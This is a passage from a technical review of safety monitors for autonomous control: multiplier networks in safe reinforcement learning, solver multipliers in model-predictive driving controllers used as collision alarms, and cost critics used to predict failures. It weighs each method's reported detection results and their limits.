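Designers can reduce the problem by starting some training episodes in dangerous states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) did this with a simulated quadrotor, a small drone that had to stay at an altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The drone started at random altitudes from 0.25 to 1.75, with random speeds and tilts, so training included states from which it was bound to break the limit. This is easy in a simulator, but doing it with a real drone would mean causing crashes on purpose.

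### Capping λ(s)

An unbounded multiplier also causes trouble in training, because a few infeasible states can dominate the objective. Yu, Ma and colleagues therefore cap λ(s) at a large value $\lambda_{\max}$. Their method replaces the cost critic with a safety value function. If $h(s)$ is positive whenever a state breaks the limit, the function for policy $\pi$ is

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

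which is the worst violation along the path ahead. This stays positive in an infeasible state, so λ(s) rises until it reaches the cap. They prove that as the cap grows, the solution approaches that of the original problem, in which the policy maximises reward from feasible states and minimises the worst violation from infeasible ones.

A monitor could treat any state whose multiplier reaches $\lambda_{\max}$ as infeasible. *Joint Synthesis* requires the cap to be higher than the largest optimal multiplier of any feasible state, and this alarm rule has the same requirement. If a feasible state needs a multiplier of 5 and the cap is 4, that state will reach the cap too. The threshold of 2 in Feasible Actor-Critic comes from average gradient sizes, which do not guarantee that it exceeds the largest multiplier a feasible state needs. Engineers do not know that largest multiplier in advance, and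 if they choose a very high cap to be safe, rare infeasible states may never reach it. The cap also hides differences in severity, because a slight unavoidable violation and a catastrophic one end up with the same λ(s).

The multiplier network also learns slowly by design. The convergence proof of Yu, Ma and colleagues requires the critics to learn fastest and the multipliers slowest, with the policy in between. In their quadrotor experiments, the multiplier network's initial learning rate was $6\times10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for the critics. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that, because of this slow schedule, the network can be seen as capturing "the overall trends of feasibility". Overall trends are enough to steer training, but a monitor has to distinguish between individual states, such as a car 12 metres from an obstacle and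 a car 8 metres from it.

### Oscillation and errors in nearby states

Multiplier networks also oscillate during training, as single multipliers do. Ma and colleagues tried to limit this by updating the network less often than the policy and by waiting to train it until the predicted cost was close to the limit, but they still list oscillation as an unsolved problem. In the saved network, λ(s) may therefore be near a peak in some states and near a trough in others.

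Errors can also spread between states. Suppose that the network's parameters are $w$ and that training updates them by gradient ascent at one state $s$. For a small step, the multiplier at another state $s'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda(s')\approx\eta\,\big(V_C^\pi(s)-d\big)\,\nabla_w\lambda(s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda(s').$$

In a table, the product of the two gradients is zero unless the states are the same, but in a network, similar inputs usually have similar gradients. If the product is 80% as large for a safe neighbour as for the hazard, updates that raise λ from 0 to 3 at the hazard also raise it to 2.4 at the neighbour, enough to cause a false alarm at a threshold of 2. Visits to the neighbour can correct this, but they may also lower λ at the hazard.

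*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this spread as one reason why multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers. The other reason it gives is forgetting. When the policy changes, it visits different states, and training on those states can erase a valid penalty at a hazard it no longer visits. In a monitor, spread causes false alarms next to hazards, and forgetting causes missed alarms at hazards the agent has learned to avoid.

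### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

Zhang and colleagues change both the policy's objective and the way the multiplier network learns. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast cost from state $x$, with a positive value meaning that the policy breaks the constraint. They add a quadratic penalty, so that a state with positive $F$ contributes

$$\lambda(x)F(x)+\frac{\rho}{2}F(x)^2$$

to the policy's loss. The weight on a little extra cost is then $\lambda+\rho F$ instead of just λ. At $\rho=5$, a rise in $F$ from 0 to 0.4 increases this weight by 2 at once, before λ has moved at all. The extra weight disappears as soon as the policy becomes safe again, which reduces the overshoot caused by a slow multiplier. Training starts with a smaller ρ and raises it by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

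The multiplier network then learns by regression. For each state in a batch, the algorithm computes the target

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\big)$$

and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Gradient ascent only pushes λ up or down, by an amount that depends on the network's gradients. Regression sets a specific value for each state in the batch, including safe states near a hazard. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but went back to gradient ascent for the multipliers, training oscillated more.

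As written, the target could never lower a multiplier, because the method's cost is 1 for each step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. $F$ therefore cannot be negative, and the target is never below the current λ. A state that the policy had learned to handle safely would keep its old penalty. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint to $F\le0.1$, which they say prevents overly cautious policies. This also allows λ to decrease. With $F-0.1$ in place of $F$ and ρ at 5, the target for a completely safe state is 0.5 below its current multiplier, or zero if the multiplier is already smaller than 0.5.

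Multipliers still rise much faster than they fall. If the critic briefly forecasts a cost of 10.1 in a safe state, the target jumps by 50. Undoing this takes 100 rounds with a forecast of zero. The network moves only part of the way to each target, but that slows the rise as well as the fall. An early overestimate by the critic can therefore make a safe state look dangerous for a long time, especially if the agent seldom visits it.

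The tolerance also determines how far ahead a danger can be and still raise λ. With the method's discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation lasting one step raises $F$ above the tolerance of 0.1 only if it is at most 229 steps away. At 300 steps, its discounted cost is only 0.05, so λ falls as if the state were safe. A smaller tolerance would give earlier warnings, but it would also reduce the largest possible downward correction, so false hazards would last longer.

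Zhang and colleagues prove that their multipliers converge to an optimal solution. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly, and that reward and cost have convenient shapes as functions of the policy. It also assumes that an optimal set of multipliers exists, but none does if any starting state is infeasible, because λ has no finite optimum there. The theorem therefore does not cover the states that an infeasibility alarm is supposed to detect.

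### The Safety-Gymnasium results

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others on eight tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five runs of four million steps for each task. The other methods included one with a single multiplier, one with the control-theory update of Stooke and colleagues, and one with the multiplier network from Feasible Actor-Critic. Most of them shared an underlying learning algorithm. Over the last tenth of training, the new method had the best overall balance of return and cost. The Feasible Actor-Critic multiplier network oscillated strongly, and in the harder button-pressing tasks the policy trained with it was too cautious to earn a good return.

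The heat maps of λ, which show its value at each position for several agent speeds, are more relevant to monitoring. In a task where the agent must reach a target without entering marked obstacles, the new network gives high values inside the obstacles when the agent is at rest. As speed increases, the high values spread into the surrounding area, as expected, since a faster agent needs more room to brake. The older network separates safe and dangerous areas poorly, and at high speed its output is high almost everywhere. An alarm based on it would therefore sound nearly all the time at high speed, or almost never if the engineer set the threshold above those values.

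In another task, the agent must circle anticlockwise without crossing a boundary. The new network's map is symmetrical when the agent is stationary. When the agent is moving east, high values shift to the right, especially the lower right, where the agent's momentum and its turn both carry it towards the boundary. The older network does not capture this effect of speed. Agents rarely reached the highest speeds during training, so Zhang and colleagues take the sensible pattern at those speeds as a sign that the new network generalises.

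In the obstacle maps, λ falls as speed rises inside the obstacles, because a faster agent leaves sooner and breaks the limit for fewer steps. That is correct for a cost that counts steps, but it can make λ a misleading measure of danger. For a real vehicle inside a pedestrian area, λ would be lower for driving through quickly than for stopping there. A designer could fix this with a cost that rises with speed.

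Zhang and colleagues describe their multipliers as "well-calibrated" based on the heat maps. λ is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated in the usual sense unless it is first converted into one. They could have plotted a reliability curve by grouping states by λ and measuring how often harm followed in each group, but the paper has no such curve and reports no detection or false-alarm rate. The maps compare two multiplier networks and omit the cost critic, which should show much of the same pattern because it directly predicts how many steps of violation lie ahead. It is therefore unclear whether λ adds anything to the critic from the same training run.

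### Measurements that nobody has reported

Several of these studies had what they needed to test λ(s) properly, but used it to test other things. In the braking example, a formula gives the exact boundary between feasible and infeasible states. Ma and colleagues checked 10,000 starting states against it, but for a policy trained with a single multiplier. Yu, Ma and colleagues computed the exact feasible region for a simple two-dimensional system and found that their learned region matched it closely. They took the learned region from the safety value function, although the same training run also produced λ(s). In *Joint Synthesis*, the exhaustive search labeled infeasible states, and the study used those labels to check where the agent went.

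Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) trained a state-wise multiplier for a simulated three-lane highway in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a paper first presented at a 2023 conference. They repeat the zero, finite and infinite interpretation but do not give the value of their threshold for infinity. Over 1,000 test episodes, the learned policy hit another vehicle or left the road in 30.8% of episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic. Those runs contain hundreds of failures, enough to measure how often λ(s) crossed the threshold before a failure and how often it did so when nothing went wrong. The paper reports only how safely and how well the car drove, and no later study appears to have published alarm and miss rates for a multiplier network.

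## Multipliers computed by the controller at every step

Some controllers solve a constrained optimization problem at every control step, and solver multipliers are the Lagrange multipliers from that problem. Because they aren't learned, they avoid the trouble that multiplier networks have with rarely visited states. They have also been tested more thoroughly as a warning signal than any other dual variable, although a good result for them is not evidence that learned multipliers work.

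### Planning with barrier constraints

These controllers use model-predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller uses a model to predict how the system will behave over a short period ahead, called the horizon, and searches for the sequence of actions that performs best within the constraints. It carries out the first action, measures the new state and plans again. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25 °C. The temperature is 22 °C, but the forecast sunshine would raise it to 28 °C within three steps, so the controller starts cooling now. Because the constraints apply to predicted states, a multiplier can become positive before the system violates a constraint.

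Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, tested whether such multipliers can warn of collisions. Their controller drives a simulated car at one-tenth scale and plans 22 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.1 seconds ahead. It tries to hold a speed of 3 m/s and a set position across the road, with penalties for hard acceleration and steering. For each other car it computes a barrier function $h=D^2-0.6^2$, where $D$ is the distance to that car in metres, and the plan has to satisfy

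$$(1-\gamma)\,h_k-h_{k+1}\le s_k,\qquad s_k\ge 0,$$

at every step $k$, with $\gamma=0.35$. When the slack $s_k$ is zero, $h$ can lose at most 35% of its value in one step, so the car may close in quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets near. A positive slack permits an exception, and the controller adds a penalty of $\rho s_k^2$ to its objective for it, with $\rho=1000$. The edges of the road enter the problem as separate hard limits, which keeps the pressure of staying on the road out of the multipliers for other cars.

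### A braking example

Chahine and colleagues explain the multiplier with a simpler problem, in which a car drives straight at an obstacle. In one step, the car covers $v\,\Delta t+\tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2$. If $d-d_{\min}$ is the spare gap, the barrier condition lets the car use up at most $\gamma(d-d_{\min})$ of it, so the acceleration cannot exceed

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\frac{2}{\Delta t^2}\big(\gamma(d-d_{\min})-v\,\Delta t\big).$$

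The controller picks the permitted acceleration closest to the task's preferred value, $a_{\text{nom}}$, by minimising $\tfrac12(a-a_{\text{nom}})^2$. The multiplier is then $\lambda=\max(0,\ a_{\text{nom}}-a_{\text{safe}})$, the size of the correction. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, $\gamma=0.35$ and a spare gap of 0.4 metres, the formula gives the following values, with accelerations in m/s².

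| Speed (m/s) | Preferred acceleration | Safe limit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| 3 | +2 | −8 | 10 |
| 3 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

At the same distance, λ rises from 0 to 8 when the car travels half a metre per second faster, which is why Chahine and colleagues describe the signal as a measure of difficulty rather than proximity. The last row shows a weakness of the signal, because the car is as close and as fast as in the two rows above, but λ is zero since the task already calls for hard braking.

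In the first row, the car also has no room to delay braking. The simulated tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.8, so the car can brake at no more than about 7.8 m/s². It needs 0.4 metres to stop from 2.5 m/s, which is the whole spare gap. In this one-step problem, λ is therefore still zero at the last moment when braking can preserve the margin. With a controller that plans 22 steps ahead, λ can rise above zero earlier, because the later steps of the plan reach the constraint sooner.

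### From multipliers to an alarm

The full controller produces one multiplier for each other car at each planned step. Chahine and colleagues add them up into a single number, the dual stress:

$$S_\lambda(t)=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}0.95^{k}\,\lambda_{i,k}\,\Delta b.$$

The weight $0.95^k$ falls from 1 at the start of the plan to 0.34 at the end, so conflicts early in the plan count for more. The constant $\Delta b$ only changes the units. It expresses each multiplier as the effect of shrinking the 0.6-metre circle by a fixed amount.

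The monitor then subtracts a baseline, the median stress over the first ten steps of the drive, and raises an alarm when the difference crosses a threshold. A danger present from the start becomes part of the baseline. If stress is 40 throughout the first half second and then climbs to 60, the monitor registers a rise of only 20. This may rarely matter on short simulated drives, but a vehicle that operates all day would need a rule for when to take a new baseline.

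When the solver finds no valid plan, that step has no multipliers, and the monitor keeps the last valid value. Reading the multipliers takes almost no extra computation, because the controller has to solve the problem anyway.

### The test on crossing traffic

In each test scenario, six other cars crossed the car's path at random angles, speeds and times. A physics simulator added tyre slip, steering lag and limits on drive torque, none of which the controller's model included. Chahine and colleagues used 500 scenarios to set the thresholds and a separate 2,000 for the test, and they fixed their hypotheses and pass mark in advance.

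They compared the stress alarm with 15 geometric detectors. Twelve assume that every car continues at constant velocity and check whether the predicted clearance becomes too small within a given time, from 0.2 to 1.1 seconds. The other three use the rate at which the clearance shrinks, the time to collision and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. The geometric channel raises an alarm when any of the 15 does. They limited each channel's false-alarm rate to 10%, measured on scenarios in which no car came close, so an alarm before a near miss did not count as false.

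The car could still have avoided 309 of the 316 collisions by braking after the first step. The study calls these collisions brakeable. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would have worked.

| Which channel gave a timely alarm | Brakeable collisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 128 |
| Stress only | 85 |
| Geometry only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

The stress alarm covered 213 of the 309 collisions (69%), and the 15 geometric detectors covered 146 (47%). Together they covered 75%, but nobody tuned the combined alarm to the 10% false-alarm budget, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 20% if the two channels rarely raise false alarms on the same scenarios. The combined alarm missed 78 collisions, mostly by a small margin. An alarm sounded in all 78, at a median of 0.05 seconds after the deadline.

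The better channel depends on how much warning the operator needs. Stress warned of more collisions when the required lead time was at most about 0.45 seconds, and geometry warned of more when it was over about half a second. An automatic brake can use a warning of about 0.45 seconds, but a human driver usually can't.

Separation accounted for only about 15% of the variance in stress across the test set (correlation −0.39). In two scenarios with almost the same separation, stress was about 70 times as high in the one where the car had no way out.

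Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on how the 15 geometric detectors used their 10% budget, which the study doesn't make clear. If they shared it, each had to be stricter than it would have been alone, and a single well-chosen detector might have covered more than 47%. If each had its own 10%, the geometric detectors together probably raised more false alarms than stress did and still caught fewer collisions. The study doesn't report results for individual detectors or false-alarm rates on the 2,000 test scenarios, either of which would settle this.

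Chahine and colleagues also replayed the 85 collisions that only the stress alarm caught, this time braking fully from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. A high success rate was almost guaranteed, because an alarm counted as timely only if it left enough time to brake. The replay therefore mainly confirms that their formula for the braking deadline holds in the physics simulator. They acknowledge that they ran no matched control, in which the car brakes equally hard at moments without an alarm. They also did not replay any false alarms, so it is unclear how often a needless stop in crossing traffic would cause a collision.

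### Eleven changes to the conditions

Chahine and colleagues then repeated the whole test under eleven altered conditions without adjusting any threshold. Five conditions made the measurements worse, and six changed the car.

| Condition | Brakeable collisions | Caught by stress alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| Measurements 50 ms late | 578 | 147 | 25.4% |
| Measurements 100 ms late | 969 | 192 | 19.8% |
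| Noisy measurements | 289 | 74 | 25.6% |
| 5% of measurements missing | 334 | 88 | 26.3% |
| 100 ms delay, noise and missing data | 1,066 | 181 | 17.0% |
| Tyre friction −25% | 402 | 94 | 23.4% |
| Tyre friction +25% | 317 | 85 | 26.8% |
| Mass −20% | 305 | 84 | 27.5% |
| Mass +20% | 306 | 83 | 27.1% |
| Drive and brake torque −20% | 346 | 92 | 26.6% |
| Drive and brake torque +20% | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |

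Changes to the car had little effect on the share of collisions that only stress caught, but poor measurements mattered more. A 100 ms delay tripled the number of brakeable collisions, and geometry alone caught 169 of them, compared with 18 of 309 originally. When noise and missing data were added to the delay, geometry alone caught 308 and stress alone caught 181, so the advantage shifted from stress to geometry. The study does not give false-alarm rates for the altered conditions, and thresholds tuned on clean data may well have produced more false alarms than the 10% budget allowed.

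Chahine and colleagues conclude that the signal is most valuable where the controller's model differs from the real car. The experiments don't establish this, because every condition had such a mismatch and there was no run without one for comparison.

### Blocked escapes and fast crossing cars

Scripted road scenes show more directly what the signal responds to. In each of six pairs, another car cuts in along exactly the same path relative to the controlled car, but the neighbouring lane is open in one version and occupied in the other. Stress stayed at zero in all six open versions, while in all six blocked versions it rose to about 14 and set off the alarm. One severe cut-in with the lane blocked ended in a collision 2.35 seconds after the alarm. A detector that used only the distance and speed of the car cutting in could not have distinguished the two versions.

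The alarm also sounded in all 18 versions of a merging scene, each of which ended in a near miss. The alarm indicates that escape is difficult, but not how the car should respond. When the car yielded in response, it stayed safe but gained no extra clearance, and when it accelerated, it drove off the road.

The stress alarm gave little or no warning of fast crossing traffic. When a car emerged from a hidden side road at 1.5 m/s, the alarm came 0.9 seconds before the conflict. The warning was shorter at higher speeds and disappeared above about 2 m/s, while the geometric detectors still gave around 4 seconds. Chahine and colleagues attribute this to constraint pressure building up over the horizon, so that the monitor needs about a second of observation. These scenes are unusually favorable to the geometric detectors, because the crossing car holds a constant velocity and they predict its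 path exactly. The same is true of the scripted traffic in the main test, which never reacts to the controlled car. No results exist yet for reactive traffic, full-size vehicles or a physical car of any size.

### The multiplier equals the planned slack

The controller's optimisation problem implies something that Chahine and colleagues do not discuss. For one barrier constraint, the terms of the Lagrangian that contain the slack $s$ are

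$$\rho s^2-\lambda s-\mu s,$$

where $\mu\ge0$ is the multiplier on the requirement that $s\ge0$. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to $s$ is zero, so

$$2\rho s=\lambda+\mu.$$

If $s$ is positive, complementary slackness makes $\mu$ zero, which leaves $\lambda=2\rho s$. If $s$ is zero, then $\lambda+\mu=0$, and since neither can be negative, λ is zero as well. Either way, up to the solver's numerical tolerance,

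$$\lambda=2\rho s=2000\,s.$$

Each multiplier is the planned slack times 2,000. Suppose $h$ is 1 and the plan lets it fall to 0.60 in the next step, but the barrier condition requires at least 0.65. The slack is 0.05 and the multiplier is 100. The cars would still be 0.98 metres apart, so a positive multiplier means that the planned approach is faster than the condition allows, not that the plan includes a collision.

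An engineer could therefore get exactly the same alarms without the multipliers by adding up the slacks with the same weights and rescaling the threshold. The slacks are primal quantities, part of the plan itself, so the study doesn't show that the multipliers contain information that the plan lacks.

The geometric detectors ignore the controller's planned path and extrapolate the controlled car along its current velocity, even when the controller has already planned to swerve. The gap between 69% and 47% may therefore come from using the plan, and a detector based on planned clearance might close much of it. The cut-in result fits this explanation, since with an open lane the controller finds a plan that needs no slack.

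The identity holds because the penalty is quadratic. With a linear penalty, $\rho s$, the same derivation gives $\rho=\lambda+\mu$, and the multiplier behaves differently.

| State of the constraint | λ with a quadratic penalty | λ with a linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Room to spare | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly at the limit | 0 | Between 0 and ρ |
| Beyond the limit by $s$ | $2\rho s$ | ρ, however large $s$ is |

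Electricity markets use the linear version. PJM (2018), the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, gives a transmission line a shadow price below the penalty while the flow is at its limit. Once the flow exceeds the limit, the price equals the penalty, and PJM has to record the size of the overload separately. PJM (2022) set the default penalty at $2,000 per megawatt-hour because operators had historically controlled most constraints for less. In such a system, the multiplier rises before any slack appears, so it could give an earlier warning, but it stops rising once the limit is exceeded. *Dual Stress* did not test a controller of this type.

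### Alternatives that use the plan directly

In the quadratic design, slack and λ are both zero whether the car satisfies the constraint comfortably or only just, so neither measures how much margin is left. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) instead uses the residual, which is the margin by which an action satisfies the barrier condition. The residual shrinks as the action gets closer to breaking the condition and turns negative when the action breaks it.

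Their monitor marks a step as bad if the residual is below a chosen value. If any of the last five steps was bad, the system switches from the ordinary controller to a cautious one, which constrains the average of the worst 5% of sampled outcomes. They tested it in simulation with three pedestrians and position errors of up to 5 metres in each direction. The ordinary controller completed 67% of 300 runs without coming too close to anyone, compared with 98% for the cautious controller used throughout and 96% for switching between the two. Switching took less than half the computing time of using the cautious controller throughout. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't give the monitor's own rate of misses or false alarms.

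Slack is also a flawed danger signal in *Dual Stress* because the controller weighs it against progress. With a finite penalty, the controller may plan a small violation to avoid slowing the car too much, even when a fully compliant plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) separates safety from the task. It first finds the smallest slacks that make the safety problem solvable, ignoring the task, and then looks for an action close to the one the task prefers. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) restates the result that the minimum total slack is zero throughout a safe set of states and positive outside it, which makes it a cleaner measure of danger than a multiplier that changes with the task. This approach requires an extra optimisation at every step, but the 2022 method reduces the computation by training a neural network to approximate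 the answer.

### When the solver fails

Solver multipliers can be unavailable when an operator most needs them. In *Dual Stress*, the barrier constraints cannot make the problem unsolvable, because their slack can grow as large as necessary. The solver fails only when the hard limits, such as the edges of the road, cannot all be met, or when it does not converge. The monitor then holds its last value. If that value was low, the alarm stays silent throughout the failure, and if it was high, the alarm continues after the danger has passed. Chahine and colleagues set this rule before collecting data, but they don't report how many steps it affected.

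Treating every solver failure as an alarm would instead cause false alarms. Chang and colleagues point out that a controller that runs 20 to 50 times a second often gets the same "infeasible" message whether no solution exists or the solver stopped too early. Across the controllers in their hardest test, the solver returned this message on 12% to 18% of steps, even in successful runs. Their second monitor therefore switches to the cautious controller only if the message coincides with a recent bad step. It completed 94% of runs, slightly fewer than the monitor that checks the residual at every step.

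*Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints* (2023) describes a controller designed to act before the failure. Alongside its main problem, the controller solves a small linear problem that measures how close the main one is to having no solution. When this measure falls below a threshold, control passes gradually to a backup controller. Unlike a held multiplier, the measure keeps changing as the system approaches failure.

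### Other uses of solver multipliers

Elsewhere, engineers mostly use solver multipliers to explain what a controller is doing. In refineries and chemical plants, commercial control systems already display shadow prices, and Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, use them to help operators understand unexpected decisions, such as a cut in the feed rate. They derive the prices as

$$\lambda^{\mathsf T}=c_u^{\mathsf T}\,G_A^{-1},$$

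where $c_u$ contains the economic costs of the adjustments still available and $G_A$ describes how those adjustments affect the quantities at their limits. As with the delivery robot, these prices reflect what is at stake economically, not how harmful it would be to cross a limit. A single price can also hide opposing effects. In their worked example, one adjustment contributes about 81 to a price and another takes away 25, leaving 56.

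Naagarajan and colleagues combine multipliers with physical knowledge and historical data to generate explanations for controllers in greenhouses, buildings and a chemical process. For the building, explanations based on multipliers alone scored 0.192 for accuracy on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.394 for the full method. Thresholds for deciding which constraints were active worked well when calibrated on the same system, but thresholds from other systems reduced explanation accuracy for the chemical process by about a fifth. Naagarajan and colleagues also warn that multipliers are sometimes not unique. If two constraints impose the same limit, a total multiplier of 8 can be split as 8 and 0 or as 4 and 4, and an alarm on individual multipliers could depend on which split the solver returned.

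Low multipliers can be used to indicate that there is little danger. *Scalable Multi-modal Model Predictive Control via Duality-based Interaction Predictions* (2024) describes a driving controller that drops the collision constraint for another vehicle when the constraint's estimated multiplier is small enough. This saves computation, but an estimate that is wrongly low is riskier here than in a monitor, because the controller then plans as if that vehicle were absent.

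Power-grid engineers use multipliers to detect errors in their model of the grid. *Local Cyber-Physical Attack for Masking Line Outage and Topology Attack* (2018) outlines the method. Software estimates the state of the grid from measurements, computes a multiplier for each model parameter, such as a property of a line, and divides it by its expected spread. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the software identifies that parameter as wrong. When the model is right, these normalised multipliers follow a known bell-shaped distribution, so engineers can calculate in advance how often a given threshold will produce a false alarm. *Dual Stress* has no such distribution, so it had to set its threshold by trial on simulated drives.

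The closest thing to a test with people comes from remote control of drones. Zhang, Yang and Khurshid (2019), in *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, gave pilots a joystick that pushes back when a command is unsafe, with a force proportional to the difference between the command and the nearest safe one. In the one-dimensional braking example, that difference equals λ. The pilot keeps full control, so the force acts only as a warning.

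Twelve people each flew a simulated drone down a corridor eight times under each of three conditions. They crashed in 23 of 96 flights with no warning force, in 25 with an older method that pushes away from the most threatening obstacle, and in 3 with the new method. They also rated the new method as taking less effort than the other two conditions. Part of the benefit may come from the direction of the force, which guides the pilot's hand towards a safe command. A multiplier alone has no direction, so a warning light driven by λ might help much less.

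## Cost critics as predictors of harm

A cost critic works with almost any policy because it needs only the current state and the action the policy proposes, whereas solver multipliers exist only in systems that solve an optimisation problem at every control step. A monitor can use the critic to predict the cost of each proposed action and raise an alarm when that prediction exceeds a threshold.

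Two methods from 2020 established how cost critics are used to predict harm. Both used the critic's alarm to change the robot's action without a human operator, and both trained their critics specifically for safety. The cost was 1 at a failure and 0 everywhere else, and the first failure ended the episode. Critics from ordinary constrained training often estimate the sum of many costs over an episode, so their outputs must be interpreted differently.

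### Critics that block actions

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic while a simulated robot practised an easy task, where failures are tolerable, and then reused it on a harder one. Before each step, the program samples several actions from the policy and discards those whose predicted risk of failure exceeds the threshold. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. With the critic it fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without it.

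In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent crossed the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 and took the long way round when it was 0.05.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filtered policy keeps its discounted risk of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover everything the robot meets later, and that a safe action always exists. An engineer therefore can't use the proof to judge how far to trust a critic trained on limited data.

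Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a separate recovery policy that takes control whenever the critic's forecast for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. They also measured the share of failures that happened with the recovery policy already in control, which is close to a detection rate. The table gives this share for the version whose recovery policy learned without a model of the environment. It also shows how early the alarm could sound. A failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a value of $\gamma^k$, so even a perfect critic stays below the threshold until the failure is close enough for $\gamma^k to exceed it.

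| Task | Discount factor | Threshold | Earliest warning of certain failure | Failures with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 83% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 95% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 55% |
| Maze, from camera images | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps | 72% |
| Physical robot, from camera images | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

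Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging, and suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor on tasks where recovery is hard to learn. But these figures count an alarm as a detection even if it came too late to help. They also don't account for false alarms, so a critic that kept the recovery policy in control all the time would score 100%.

The 0% for the physical robot, a surgical arm steering around obstacles, also needs careful interpretation. The table includes only failures that recovery didn't prevent, and the arm had fewer failures with this method than with the two alternatives tested. The critic may therefore have caught many dangers and missed only the ones that ended in contact. Even so, no alarm preceded any of the contacts, and Thananjeyan and colleagues identify the critic's quality as the bottleneck.

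### Is the output a probability?

Srinivasan and colleagues describe their critic's output as a probability of failure. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) notes that such critics are defined by expected cumulative cost, and that the probability is an interpretation of that quantity. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the value equals the probability of a future failure only if the discount factor is 1.

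With a discount factor of 0.99, harm that is certain to occur in 100 steps has a value of 0.37, which is lower than the 0.40 for a 40% chance of harm on the next step. Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings were a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. With these settings, a certain fall seven steps ahead has a value of 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the filter allows the action.

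If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the critic's discounted value is exactly the probability that failure comes before an imaginary clock stops. The clock stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so the chance that it is still running after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$, which is also the weight of a failure $k$ steps ahead in the critic's value. On average the clock stops after 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, and after about three at $\gamma=0.7$. Testers can check this probability against outcomes if they discount the observed failures in the same way.

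Removing the discount would make the number easier to interpret, but the critic may then fail to separate safe states from unsafe ones. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics for the navigation tasks, a higher discount factor made the forecast rise earlier on the approach to an obstacle, but if the factor was too high, high values spread over most of the map, in safe and unsafe states alike. *SCPO* (2023) does without the discount and defines its critic as the probability that the rest of the episode contains no unsafe state. This probability doesn't distinguish harm on the next step from harm at the end of the episode. An operator deciding whether to brake would usually want the chance of harm within a fixed window, such as the next three seconds.

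If the episode continues after a violation, the critic's value is an expected discounted sum of costs, not a probability. Suppose each step inside a forbidden zone has a cost of 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot at the start of a 50-step crossing has a critic value of about 39.5, and one that will enter the zone for a single step has a value of about 1. Both robots are certain to violate the limit, but the first has a higher value because its violation lasts longer.

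### Whose behaviour, and which harm?

A critic's forecast also depends on which policy acts after the proposed action. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy. If the task policy steers the robot towards a wall but the recovery policy usually turns it away, the correct forecast is low. If an engineer later removed the recovery policy and kept the critic as an alarm, its forecasts would be too low because they would still factor in the recovery policy's interventions.

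In Srinivasan and colleagues' work, reckless actions often followed cautious ones early in training, so data from that period made the cautious actions look dangerous. They therefore trained the critic on recent runs of the filtered policy. But when they computed the critic's training targets, they sampled the next action from the unfiltered policy, because otherwise the critic overestimated danger so much that it rejected most safe actions. The resulting forecast doesn't correspond exactly to either policy.

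A cost critic is also limited because it predicts only the cost it was trained on. In the block-lifting task, a failure means that a block tilts by at least 15 degrees, so the critic isn't trained to predict that the gripper is about to scratch one. In the running tasks in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the cost is the robot's speed, so a high forecast means that the critic predicts the robot will run fast, whether or not it is about to fall.

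### Why critics underestimate cost

Even for the right policy and the right cost, training tends to push the forecast too low. Suppose that two actions both have a true cost of 5, and that the critic's estimate for each is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. There are four equally likely pairs of estimates: (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6). A policy that picks the action with the lower estimate sees an average of

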